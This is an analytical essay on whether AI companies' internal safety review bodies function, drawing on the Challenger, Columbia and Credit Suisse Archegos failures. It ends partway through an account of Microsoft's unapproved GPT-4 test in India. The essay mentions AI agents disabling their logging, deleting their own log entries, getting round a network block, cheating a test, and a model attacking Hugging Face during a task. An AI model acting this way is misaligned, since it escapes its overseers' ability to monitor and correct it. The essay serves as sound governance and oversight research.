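# Internal review and oversight bodies in AI developers and governments: do they keep functioning?

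## What are internal review and oversight bodies, and what must they do to function?

An internal review body is a committee, board, council or officer that examines an organisation's own decisions for safety or legality. Hospitals have ethics committees, banks have risk committees, and the large departments of the United States government have inspectors general. Companies that build advanced AI models have set up similar bodies in recent years, partly because their own staff know first what a new model can do. A review body oversees an organisation by learning what the organisation does, judging it, and changing or stopping anything it finds unsafe or illegal. Governments must do the same for their secret programmes, which outsiders cannot inspect.

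Such arrangements are now common among AI developers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found some provision for internal or external accountability in all twelve. Only nine had set conditions for halting a deployment, and only eight for halting development. So we can't tell what a review body can do just from knowing that a company has one.

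### Who appoints them, and who decides

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is made up of board members of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's for-profit company, and reports to that board. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure on several conditions, including that the committee stay with the nonprofit. The committee can make decisions as well as give advice. Delaware's terms, reprinted in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, allow it to require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The terms also required that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC's chair, not serve on the for-profit board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI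 recapitalization* (2025).

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), also at OpenAI, is a group of staff whose advisory role is set out in the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the members for one-year terms, chooses the chair, receives the group's recommendations and makes the final decision. He can also decide without the group, so it cannot "filibuster".

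A release review board decides whether to approve particular products for release. The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, was meant to approve releases of OpenAI's models. Its members came from the two companies, and it answered to both.

Internal auditors check whether the controls that managers claim to have actually operate. In a typical company, the board's audit committee approves the choice of chief auditor and receives the auditors' reports. The auditors make findings, and managers decide what to do about them. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026, a voluntary pledge signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, includes a similar arrangement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each signatory promised an internal team that makes sure controls and monitoring work and fixes any problems,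 according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). An auditor in the strict sense would leave the repairs to others, because a team that inspects a control it has repaired is judging its own work.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees are not part of the company's management and choose their own successors. They do not approve or refuse individual models, so any influence they have over a launch comes through the directors they appoint.

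The two kinds of government body mostly advise. The president appoints the inspectors general of the large US departments with the Senate's consent, and they report to the head of their department and to Congress. They can audit, investigate and recommend, but they cannot order the department to change course. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews American counterterrorism programmes. It is independent of the agencies it examines and reports to the president and Congress. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and it needs a quorum of three to act lawfully.

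The table lists the formal powers of the main bodies at five AI companies. The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta are based on the policies that METR listed as current in December 2025. Companies often revise such policies.

| Company | Body | Who fills it | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | Can demand reports, require safeguards and halt a release |
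| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designee | Assesses models and safeguards; recommends |
| OpenAI | Board of OpenAI Ireland Limited | OpenAI | Oversees serious risks for the purposes of EU rules |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Deployment Safety Board | Both companies | Approval of OpenAI's releases, as originally set up |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees themselves | Appoints some of the company's directors |
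| Google DeepMind | Corporate governance bodies | Management | Must accept the written safety argument before general release of a model that reaches a critical capability level |
| Microsoft | Executives responsible for AI governance | Management | Approve or refuse deployment of high-risk models |
| Meta | Leadership team | Management | Approves a release, or asks for more tests or safeguards |

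No body in this table clearly has both the power to stop a release and independence from management. The executives at Microsoft and Meta can stop a release, but they belong to the management whose plans they review. Anthropic's trustees are independent of management but have no vote on any release. On paper the SSC comes closest to having both, though OpenAI's documents differ on its power. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and require information, but the power to reverse a decision belongs to the full board. The later Delaware terms give the committee itself the power to halt a release. SAG's position may also change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it intended to develop the framework further, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

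### How a matter reaches a review body

Review bodies mostly rely on staff to bring matters to them. An event that requires staff to do so, such as a planned product launch, is called a trigger. The matters that have come before a body make up its docket.

Whether a case reaches a review body depends partly on what triggers a review. Under the Preparedness Framework, staff must send a report to SAG before OpenAI deploys any frontier model externally, a trigger that is easy to recognize. Other triggers require more judgment. An agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) that OpenAI uses only internally falls under the framework if it is "significant" and represents a substantial increase in capability. An incremental update falls under it if the increase in capability is unexpectedly significant, which staff can't know without testing the update. SAG makes the final decision in ambiguous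 cases, but someone must first notice the ambiguity and report it to SAG.

Coverage is the share of the matters a body should review that reach it in time. Suppose a committee carefully reviews thirty launches in a year. Its coverage is 100 per cent if only those thirty required review, but 40 per cent if seventy-five did. Its docket and minutes would be the same in either case, so to work out their coverage, members need a count from another source of all the launches that required review.

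A rule that triggers review at launch is weakest for internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. A company may use a model on its own code and servers long before it sells access, or without ever selling it. Harm can also come before any launch. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI tightened its controls on internal testing in August 2026 after one of its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task.

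OpenAI's rules only partly cover internal use. In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. It covers models deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally, where the risk is that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it. By November, the company had described three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and required a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, staff may take those decisions to SAG, and the SSC oversees them. This goes further than a rule tied to launches, but "may" leaves the choice with staff, and it is unclear whether a power to halt a "release" covers a model used only internally.

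### Compartments, and the case for secrecy

A compartment is a unit whose information is open only to colleagues cleared for it. Intelligence agencies rely on compartments, and AI companies have been building their own.

There are good reasons to keep some information secret. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone who steals a copy of them has the model. OpenAI therefore encrypts unreleased weights and requires several people to approve access to them. Its Preparedness Framework limits access to what people need to know for their jobs. Some knowledge is also dangerous in itself. OpenAI says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting, because the relevant expertise is classified. Reviewers may also speak more frankly when their comments are confidential.

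A secret project can have full oversight if its reviewers hold the right clearances. Oversight also requires that someone has the job of examining the project, so even one that everyone in the company knows about may have none. Secrecy weakens oversight when the people running a project also decide which reviewers get access to it or whether reviewers are told it exists. OpenAI lets employees ask for a summary of SAG's recommendation, with an exception for highly sensitive information. The exception is reasonable, but it removes a check on the projects where a mistake could do the most harm.

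Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether an oversight body is active or idle. In an interview with O'Brien (2025) for *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

### Five conditions for real oversight

A body exercises real oversight when five things are true:

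1. It has its members and its quorum.
2. It learns of matters in time to affect them.
3. It has the staff and skill to judge them.
4. It can change or stop a decision.
5. The organisation carries out what it decides.

An invented case shows why all five conditions have to hold. A company's launch board has five members and a quorum of three. On Monday, an engineering team plans to give 2,000 colleagues a new coding agent by Friday. The agent has a flaw that makes it turn off logging when logging slows it down. If everything works, the board gets the test results on Tuesday, its security engineer spots the gaps in the logs, the board orders a fix, and the team postpones the rollout until the agent is fixed.

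The same board could fail in five ways. If three of its five members have resigned, the security engineer can write a memo raising concerns, but the board cannot vote. If the team calls its rollout an "experiment", which does not trigger a review, the members may not hear about the agent until a month later. If 200 pages of papers arrive on Thursday evening while the security engineer is on leave, the other members may read only the summary. If the board finds the flaw but can only recommend a delay, the chief executive can go ahead anyway. Even if the board has the power to order the fix and does so, the team may agree and then get busy with other work, with nobody checking that the fix was made.

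On Friday the same flawed agent goes to the same 2,000 people every time. Four working parts out of five bought nothing.

Partial failures add up in a similar way, so a body can score fairly well on every measure and still miss most of what it exists to catch. If each of the five conditions holds for 80 per cent of matters, and the failures are independent, all five hold for about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). Real failures probably overlap, since a manager who hides one project may well ignore the ruling on the next, and the share would then be somewhat higher.

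The third condition gets less attention than the fourth, perhaps because a power to halt releases is easier to write into an agreement than a staff budget. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic about the SSC, particularly if it could hire staff. Later, in September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the committee in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026).

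An advisory body can be useful, since a chief executive may follow good advice every time. But its influence lasts only as long as the person receiving the advice wants it or fears someone who will read a record of it. SAG's recommendations leave a written record, and the SSC or the board may later ask why leadership overrode one. An advisory body meets the fourth condition when someone above the decision-maker both sees the advice and can act on it.

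### Four ways of ceasing to function

Abolition is the plainest. The organisation dissolves the body, or folds it into another department, and anyone who looks for it finds it gone.

A review or oversight body can lose its quorum when members resign or their terms end and nobody appoints successors. It can then no longer take formal decisions, although it keeps its name, its website and often its staff. Outsiders can usually detect this by counting the members, if the organisation publishes the membership list and the quorum rule.

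A bypass is a decision made without the review that the rules require. It can happen even when the review body has its members, meets every month and handles the cases it receives well. Whether a decision counts as a bypass depends on what the rules allow. If OpenAI's chief executive approves a deployment without waiting for SAG's recommendation, that is not a bypass, because the Preparedness Framework allows him to decide without the group. A company that writes broad exceptions into its rules can therefore comply with them fully while doing very little review.

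In the remaining case, the body meets and considers the right matters, but nothing changes as a result. Its members may lack the skill to find the problem or the power to act on it, or managers may ignore their rulings. This failure is the hardest to establish from outside because a working body can leave similar records. Engineers who expect a strict review may fix their models beforehand, so the reviewers rightly approve everything they see. A count of vetoes therefore cannot distinguish a working body from an ineffective one. That requires knowing what the proposals looked like before anyone thought about the review, and what the engineers changed because of it.

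## Why can a review body keep its form after losing its function?

A review body can stop doing its job without anyone deciding that it should. Its members still meet, its staff still write papers, and colleagues elsewhere assume that somebody is checking the dangerous work. Sociologists have offered several explanations. The inquiries into the loss of two NASA space shuttles, and into the collapse of an investment firm that cost the bank Credit Suisse $5.5 billion, are detailed enough to test them.

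### Structures adopted for legitimacy

The best-known explanation comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which distinguishes an organisation's formal structure (its offices, departments, positions and programmes) from the work people do each day. Managers usually justify the structure as a way to coordinate the work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations also adopt offices and procedures because courts, governments, professions and public opinion regard them as proper. An organisation that has them gains legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve its work. Meyer and Rowan give the example of safety programmes, which organisations add once safety becomes a public issue and a profession grows up around it.

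The new structure then interferes with the work, because its general rules fit particular cases badly and take time to follow. If managers checked closely whether the work matched the rules, they would mostly record mismatches, which would damage the legitimacy they wanted. So they inspect little, keep goals vague and leave the details to professionals. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals define their job as treating patients and try to ignore information on cure rates. Meyer and Rowan called this separation of formal structure from actual work "decoupling".

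Daily work still goes smoothly in a decoupled organisation because people assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly. They overlook signs to the contrary, partly to save everyone embarrassment. A serious inspection breaks with that assumption and lowers morale. Reviewers are therefore in an awkward position, because they have to check what everyone else takes on trust.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge. Judging whether a school has educated a pupil, for example, is much harder than inspecting a car. Safety review is also hard to judge, because when it succeeds, nothing happens. Their article is a theoretical argument with illustrations, so it doesn't measure how common decoupling is.

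### When an exception becomes the standard

Decoupling explains why people avoid looking closely at a hazard, but people can also study one for years and still accept it. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened at NASA before it launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in a joint of one of the booster rockets.

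Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers notice that a part isn't performing as designed, study the problem, judge the risk acceptable and let the shuttle fly. It returns safely, which seems to confirm their judgement. When a later flight comes back with more damage, they compare it with the damage they have already accepted rather than with the original design, so each accepted anomaly becomes the baseline for the next. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, and Vaughan found that NASA's engineers and managers had mostly followed procedure as they understood it.

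The history of the O-rings fits her description well. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, reported in June 1986 that the first nine shuttle flights had only one O-ring anomaly in the joints between booster segments. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the flights had one.

Damage to a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, was a clear warning in 1985. Engineers had forecast that hot gas would erode the main O-ring by at most 0.070 inches and the backup by at most 0.004. After one flight they measured 0.171 and 0.032 inches. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, placed a formal "launch constraint" on the next six flights, but the shuttle kept flying. Marshall didn't tell the managers above it about the constraint, although NASA's rules required it to.

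The Rogers Commission was harder on the managers than Vaughan was. It said that NASA and the contractor that built the boosters failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally "treated it as an acceptable flight risk". It also found that NASA had played the problem down in briefings. The disagreement matters for designing review bodies. If managers hid a danger they understood, an honest reviewer with access to the files could have caught it. But if the whole engineering community had come to see O-ring damage as normal, a reviewer trained in that community might have approved the launch too. Both accounts are probably partly true. The night before the launch, the contractor's engineers warned against launching in the cold, so at least some people still saw the danger.

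### Reviewers who depend on the people they review

NASA had a safety programme whose staff should have spotted the trend in O-ring damage. Wiley Bunn, who directed reliability and quality assurance at Marshall Space Flight Center, told the Rogers Commission that his people had the data but had never assembled it properly. If they had assembled it, he said, the trend would have been obvious.

The commission called its chapter on this programme "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, its members realised that no witness had mentioned the safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the eve of the launch, and none sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

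Part of the reason was who the safety staff worked for. Bunn reported to Marshall's director of science and engineering, who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware Bunn was supposed to check. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety units reported to the supervisors responsible for getting the shuttle ready to fly. NASA's chief engineer in Washington was responsible for safety overall and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth, which adds up to about a third of a full-time job.

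A reviewer in Bunn's position depends on the head of the reviewed unit for budget, staff and promotion, and a strict finding delays the head's work. Even without a threat, the reviewer can see which findings the head will welcome. The head can also sincerely believe that money spent on checking would do more good elsewhere.

Deadlines made this worse. NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, and its managers concluded that routine flights needed less checking. Marshall's safety workforce shrank while the flight rate rose. More flights meant more anomalies to examine and less time between launches to examine them. The review for Challenger's last flight did not cover two problems from the previous mission, a serious brake failure and another case of O-ring erosion.

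Safety officials also gave up some of their own sources of information. In 1983, the director of safety at the Johnson Space Center submitted a change that ended the centres' duty to report most flight safety problems to the shuttle programme's managers. He later said he had wanted to streamline the system.

NASA's Space Shuttle Crew Safety Panel brought together engineers, project managers and astronauts. It met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 but had effectively stopped working by 1980. When its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it with a subpanel that took over neither its members nor its functions. The commission found that this merger, though it would have looked tidy on an organisation chart, left the shuttle programme with no focal point for flight safety.

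An outside body, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, stayed active throughout. Congress had created it after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. Its members examined landing gear, tires, brakes and many management questions, but the commission found no sign that they had looked into the design of the booster joint.

### Why NASA's reforms did not last

NASA made many of the changes that the Rogers Commission recommended and resumed flights in 1988. In February 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, with its crew of seven, after a piece of insulating foam damaged the heat protection during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), a silent safety programme, schedule pressure and too little concern about unexpected damage had all returned by then.

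NASA had never fully carried out the reform meant to make safety oversight independent. The Rogers Commission wanted a headquarters safety office with "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency, but NASA created the office without that authority. Each space flight centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director.

Over the decade before the accident, the shuttle programme's budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power. The programme's workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002, and NASA outsourced some of the safety oversight. Daniel Goldin, who ran the agency for most of this period, favoured a school of management that made the people doing the work responsible for its quality and regarded internal checks and balances as unnecessary and sometimes counterproductive.

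NASA needed the shuttle to build and supply the International Space Station, so every delayed launch delayed the station. Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia board, told PBS that outside and inside forces had led the programme to emphasise cost and schedule.

All this was easier to accept because NASA flew 87 successful missions in a row between its return to flight and the loss of Columbia. In September 2001 a senior official testified that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. The flights were weak evidence of this, because NASA could well have had the same record without making the shuttle any safer. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had put the shuttle's reliability at between 97 and 99 per cent. If each flight has a 98 per cent chance of success, the chance of 87 successes in a row is about 17 per cent (0.98⁸⁷), and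 at 99 per cent it is about 42 per cent.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board put much of the blame for the accident on NASA's culture. It thought that staff still saw the agency as the "perfect place" that had landed people on the moon, and that this made them reject outside criticism. NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. But the board found in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* that safety staff had often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis.

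Culture probably mattered, but it is hard to measure, and investigators who know that an accident happened can find signs of a bad culture almost anywhere. The reporting lines and the cuts are easier to verify, and they may explain much of the relapse. The headquarters office never got the authority the commission wanted for it, so the loss of Columbia doesn't show whether a truly independent safety office would have decayed in the same way.

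### The committee that discussed Archegos

One committee at Credit Suisse can be traced from its first meeting to the kind of loss it was meant to prevent. For the bank's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), lawyers for a special committee of its board conducted more than 80 interviews and collected over 10 million documents. The bank paid for this work, and *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, pointed out that the findings largely validated the bank's initial response. But British and American regulators also sharply criticized how the bank had run the business involved.

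Archegos managed the fortune of the investor Bill Hwang. It bet on share prices through swaps, contracts under which the bank paid Archegos any gains on certain shares and Archegos paid the bank any losses. The bank held a deposit from Archegos, called margin, as protection. In 2019 the bank cut the standard margin on new swaps from an average of 20 per cent to 7.5 per cent, because Archegos's bets on falling prices then roughly balanced its bets on rising ones. By the following spring the bets no longer balanced, but the bank left the margin low.

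The bank's next steps look a lot like the normalisation of deviance. It had set a limit of $250 million on what it could lose on Archegos in a simulated market crash. In July 2020 the simulated loss reached $828 million. The business side argued for a milder simulation, called "Bad Week", and the risk managers agreed. Archegos exceeded the limit under that one too. Early in 2021 the bank lowered Archegos's credit rating and, at about the same time, doubled the limit to $500 million. The bank had recently changed how it calculated a second measure of risk, which gave staff some reason to distrust that measure but not the crash simulation.

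In March 2020, Credit Suisse lost $214 million when another hedge fund, Malachite, collapsed. The bank's board demanded an investigation and prompt action, and the Counterparty Oversight Committee was one of the resulting reforms. Senior executives from the investment bank's business and risk sides met about once a month to review risky clients and decide what to do about them, and Archegos came up for review twice.

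| | 29 September 2020 | 8 March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What members learned | A simulated loss of $921 million, against the $250 million limit; borrowing at about twice the level of similar funds | Swap positions of about $21 billion, when the next-largest client had $5 billion |
| What they decided | Credit staff would report any changes, and the committee would return to Archegos at a future meeting | Move Archegos within weeks to a margin that rises with risk; if there was no progress by mid-March, ask for another $250 million |
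| What they put off | Any deadline for ending the breaches or for discussing Archegos again | Any demand that matched the size of the risk |
| What happened next | The committee didn't discuss Archegos for more than five months | The bank never collected the $250 million, and Archegos defaulted on 26 March |

At the September meeting, the head of the business's own risk unit told members that his unit and the credit risk staff had already agreed on measures to reduce the risk. Nobody seems to have challenged the measures. The minutes also record a request for a comparison between the margin Archegos had posted and the margin the bank's standard rules would require. Nobody produced it, and the staff who dealt with Archegos could not later recall being asked.

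When the bank's software engineers finally ran a similar calculation in February 2021, the gap came to $3 billion. The head of the business's risk unit asked for gentler rules, which brought the extra deposit down to about $1.3 billion. The investigators found no evidence that he gave the larger figure to the bank's independent credit risk staff. In March the committee settled on $250 million, a twelfth of the original gap, and none of those present could later explain how they had arrived at that amount.

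Over the following days Archegos cancelled three calls about the new margin, and the bank returned $2.4 billion of Archegos's spare deposit. The staff who approved these payments believed the bank had no legal right to refuse them. But the bank could have demanded a larger deposit on three days' notice, and the investigators found no sign that anyone considered doing so. The bank eventually lost about $5.5 billion on a client that had brought in roughly $17 million in 2020.

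### When everyone assumes that someone else has checked

The head of the business's risk unit had worked in sales and handled the Archegos account for years, and he remained Archegos's main contact in his new job. The credit risk staff were formally independent of the business, but they too repeated its worry that a sudden increase in margin might drive the client away. So dependence was part of the problem at Credit Suisse, as it had been at NASA. The bank is also a clear example of another mechanism, diffusion of responsibility, in which each of several people or bodies does less because each assumes that another is handling the matter.

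Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) lists seven units and committees at Credit Suisse with some responsibility for the kind of risk Archegos posed. Archegos appeared in the papers of four other risk committees 45 times in 2020 and 2021, usually on a crowded slide, but the minutes of only eight meetings mention it. It appeared in the board's papers once, on page 47 of an appendix. The division that dealt with Archegos had two heads, and each told the investigators that the American swaps business was not his responsibility.

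The oversight committee seems to have made this worse. Three days after its first meeting, the credit risk staff asked for a temporary increase in another of the limits on Archegos. Both they and the official who endorsed the request and passed it on mentioned that the committee had discussed the client that week. The executive who approved it was one of the committee's two chairs. The committee had set no conditions or deadline, but its discussion had become part of the case for letting Archegos take more risk.

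The committee's escalation rules had a similar flaw. Members were to refer a client to the head of the investment bank only if they couldn't agree on a decision, and they rarely challenged each other, so they had little to refer. The Credit Suisse investigators concluded that the committee had given attendees "false comfort". Thomas Gottstein, the chief executive, told reporters that Archegos "was discussed, but it was not escalated", according to Fortune (2021). The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing of Archegos on the evening of 24 March, two days before it defaulted.

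Meyer and Rowan's theory fits some of this. The bank's leaders responded to a demand from the board by creating a committee, and the head of the investment bank, who had helped set it up, didn't remember following up on its work. But Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations to avoid collecting embarrassing data, and Credit Suisse produced such data every week. Senior managers received reports on Archegos and did nothing about them. The investigators found no fraud or ill intent, and attributed much of the failure to inexperienced, overstretched staff. Inexperience and overwork are a simpler explanation than decoupling, and it is hard to tell the two explanations apart with evidence from one bank.

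### Can a structure adopted for show acquire force?

A review body set up for appearances may still come to function. Meyer and Rowan argued that people who publicly commit themselves to a structure often feel obliged to make it work, and put real effort into doing so behind the scenes. A company might set up a safety committee to please regulators and then hire people who take the job seriously. Those people gain a title, a place on the agenda and a written mandate they can cite when a manager tells them to drop something.

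Even Credit Suisse shows traces of this. The analyst who covered Archegos had complained to his supervisor that the business's risk unit lacked people willing to push back. The new committee gave him and his colleagues somewhere to raise the problem, and they got Archegos onto its agenda twice. The committee was also improving, though more slowly than Archegos was growing. By March its papers explained why each client was on the agenda and what members needed to decide, and it named a responsible person and a target date in its decision on Archegos.

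This is weak evidence, since the committee failed anyway, but it is some reason not to dismiss a review body just because a company created it under pressure. By contrast, NASA's Crew Safety Panel started with real work to do and had already declined by the time its chairman retired.

### How far the cases carry over to AI developers

Dependence carries over most directly, because it follows from who appoints and pays the reviewers. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group need the chief executive to reappoint them each year, which gives them a reason to be careful about how often they object. That doesn't prove they hold back, and a chief executive who wants frank advice can get it from people he appoints. The company's Safety and Security Committee, whose members sit on the nonprofit's board, is less exposed.

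Diffusion of responsibility may also occur at a company with several layers of review. Staff who test a model may expect the advisory group to catch what they miss, while the advisory group relies on their tests and the board's committee relies on both. All three may also rely on outside evaluators. One sign of this would be a document that cites an earlier review as grounds for approval without mentioning what the reviewers decided.

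The normalisation of deviance is harder to judge in AI companies. NASA's engineers measured erosion in thousandths of an inch against a design that allowed none, and Credit Suisse had a limit in dollars. AI companies write their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and revise them as they learn more about their models. Some revisions will be sensible corrections, and others may resemble Credit Suisse's switch to "Bad Week". Timing can help to tell them apart. A company is doing what Credit Suisse did in early 2021 if it relaxes a threshold just after one of its models has crossed it, while its own assessment of the risk is getting worse.

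Millions of people may use an AI model within days of its release, so ordinary faults come to light much faster than a worn seal inside a shuttle's rocket booster. But each new model can do things that the last one couldn't, so a run of safe releases is even weaker evidence about the next release than 87 safe flights were about Columbia's final one.

Both inquiries also took place because something had gone badly wrong. Other banks may have had equally weak committees but lost nothing, and so were never investigated in the same way. The two cases therefore show how a review body can fail, but not how likely one at an AI company is to fail. Formal secrecy also played little part in either failure. The members of the Credit Suisse committee had the alarming figures, whereas reviewers at an AI company that compartmentalizes information may never see the equivalent.

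## How do divided organisations keep information from their review bodies?

The members of the Credit Suisse committee had the figures on Archegos in front of them. Many reviewers never see the information they need, even when nobody is hiding it, because the people who notice a danger work in a different part of the organisation. Diane Vaughan, in her book on the Challenger launch, called this problem "structural secrecy". She meant that the way an organisation divides its work, passes on information and deals with its regulators can keep people from knowing and understanding what goes on inside it.

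Structural secrecy keeps information from reviewers even though nobody deliberately withholds it. Specialists write for other specialists, managers receive more documents than they can read, and reviewers depend on the people they review for information. Everyone may pass on exactly what the rules require, and the reviewers still don't find out. Outsiders find this hard to distinguish from a cover-up, because the review body is equally ignorant in both cases.

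### Four ways to lose a warning

Sometimes the people who know about a problem are not allowed to tell the reviewers. An engineer on a compartmented project may discuss her work only with colleagues on the project's access list, which may not include the safety committee. Secret government programmes have long worked this way, and AI companies have adopted similar rules. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had introduced "information tenting", which limits how many employees know about sensitive algorithms and new products. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only colleagues who had joined the project could discuss it in shared office space.

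OpenAI had a security reason for this. It suspected DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, of using the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own, and it tightened its rules faster after DeepSeek released a rival model. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was another reason to restrict internal access, since OpenAI's agents used a password-like credential shared by many separate tests. But adding three committee members to an access list of forty engineers increases the number of people who could leak by only 7.5 per cent, and the three may need only the test results, not the algorithm.

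Even where everyone can talk freely, each unit may hold one piece of the problem that looks harmless alone. Suppose a network team sees odd requests from a test machine, a research team sees a model's score jump, and an accounts team sees that a test used twice its normal computing time. Each team can think of an innocent explanation. Someone who had all three facts might suspect that the model was cheating by getting help from outside the test, but no one has all three, so no one reports the suspicion. At NASA, the safety staff at Marshall had the data on O-ring damage for years without putting it together.

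Vaughan sorted the danger signals at NASA into three kinds: mixed, weak and routine. Mixed signals were bad results followed by good ones. Weak signals were damage whose cause seemed unlikely to recur. Routine signals had become so familiar that another case no longer stood out. A committee that asks staff to report anything alarming will miss all three kinds, because staff don't find them alarming.

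Managers also shorten warnings before passing them up, and a shorter warning usually sounds milder. A tester might write that an agent got round its network block and reached the internet. Her manager then reports that the team found and closed a gap in the network controls, and the department's monthly summary lists one resolved infrastructure problem. All three statements are true, but only the tester's would worry a safety committee. The manager may have had only one line on a slide, although a resolved problem also makes his department look better than an open one.

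Finally, a warning can fail to reach a review body because nothing requires anyone to report it. The people who train a model, test it or use it inside the company are often the first to see a new ability, but a reporting rule tied to launches doesn't cover what they see. They also see strange behaviour every week, and some of it is expected, such as hacking during a test of hacking skills. So they have to decide for themselves whether a particular oddity is worth a committee's time, usually without knowing what the committee is already reviewing.

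### How a chain of handovers loses warnings

The more people who have to pass on a warning, the less likely it is to reach a review body. Suppose a tester at an AI company sees an agent delete entries from its own log. She tells her team leader, who tells the head of the department, who tells the safety office, whose staff tell the review committee. If each of these four handovers has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, the committee has a 41 per cent chance of hearing about the deletions (0.8⁴).

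Suppose that the staff who run the company's servers notice the same deletions and send their own warning through four separate handovers. Each route fails 59 per cent of the time. If the routes fail independently, both fail 35 per cent of the time (0.59²), so the committee receives at least one warning 65 per cent of the time.

The same arithmetic gives the results of some other arrangements:

| How the warning travels | Chance that the committee hears |
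|---|---|
| One route with four handovers | 41% |
| One route with two handovers | 64% |
| Two separate routes with four handovers each | 65% |
| Two such routes that share their last two handovers | 56% |
| One route with four handovers, plus a direct line from the tester to the committee | 88% |

Removing two handovers helps almost as much as adding a second route, and a direct line helps more than either. The second route is much less useful if both warnings go to the same department head and safety office.

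In practice, decisions to pass on warnings are rarely independent. A manager who holds back one warning because of a launch date has the same reason to hold back the next. People also pass on alarming news more readily than dull news, so the 41 per cent isn't an estimate for any actual company. Some filtering is also part of a manager's job. If 200 testers each reported one odd event a month directly to the committee, its members would receive 2,400 reports a year and soon stop reading them carefully. Managers can filter well only if they know what the committee would consider important.

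OpenAI opened a more direct route in March 2024, an "Integrity Line" on which staff can anonymously raise concerns, including about AI safety. That August, the Office of Senator Warren (2024) published a letter in which lawmakers asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how many reports the line had received and how many had reached the board. The second number matters more, because the hotline does not bypass management if a manager decides which reports go to the board.

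Review bodies can also lose a source of information when a company dissolves a safety team. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that the company told her at the end of 2024 it would dissolve her team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI. Its members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra. Those who stayed could still notice problems, but finding and reporting them might no longer be part of their work.

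### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

The clearest known case of users getting a model before its reviewers had approved it involves the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft. The two companies set up its procedures in 2021, and Microsoft described them in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Models above certain capability thresholds had to go to the DSB before their first release or before "downstream deployment", which appears to mean use in a product built on the model. Staff prepared detailed files on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including the results of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of its own products.

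The companies adopted this fairly demanding procedure before any law required it. But it depended on staff at both companies to bring each model forward for review. OpenAI knew most about the model, and Microsoft knew most about the product and when users would get it.

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, in a version of its Bing search engine in India. It did so against OpenAI's advice and without the DSB's approval. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later investigated the test for the New Yorker, drawing on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet that summarised their findings, the users didn't know they were talking to GPT-4.

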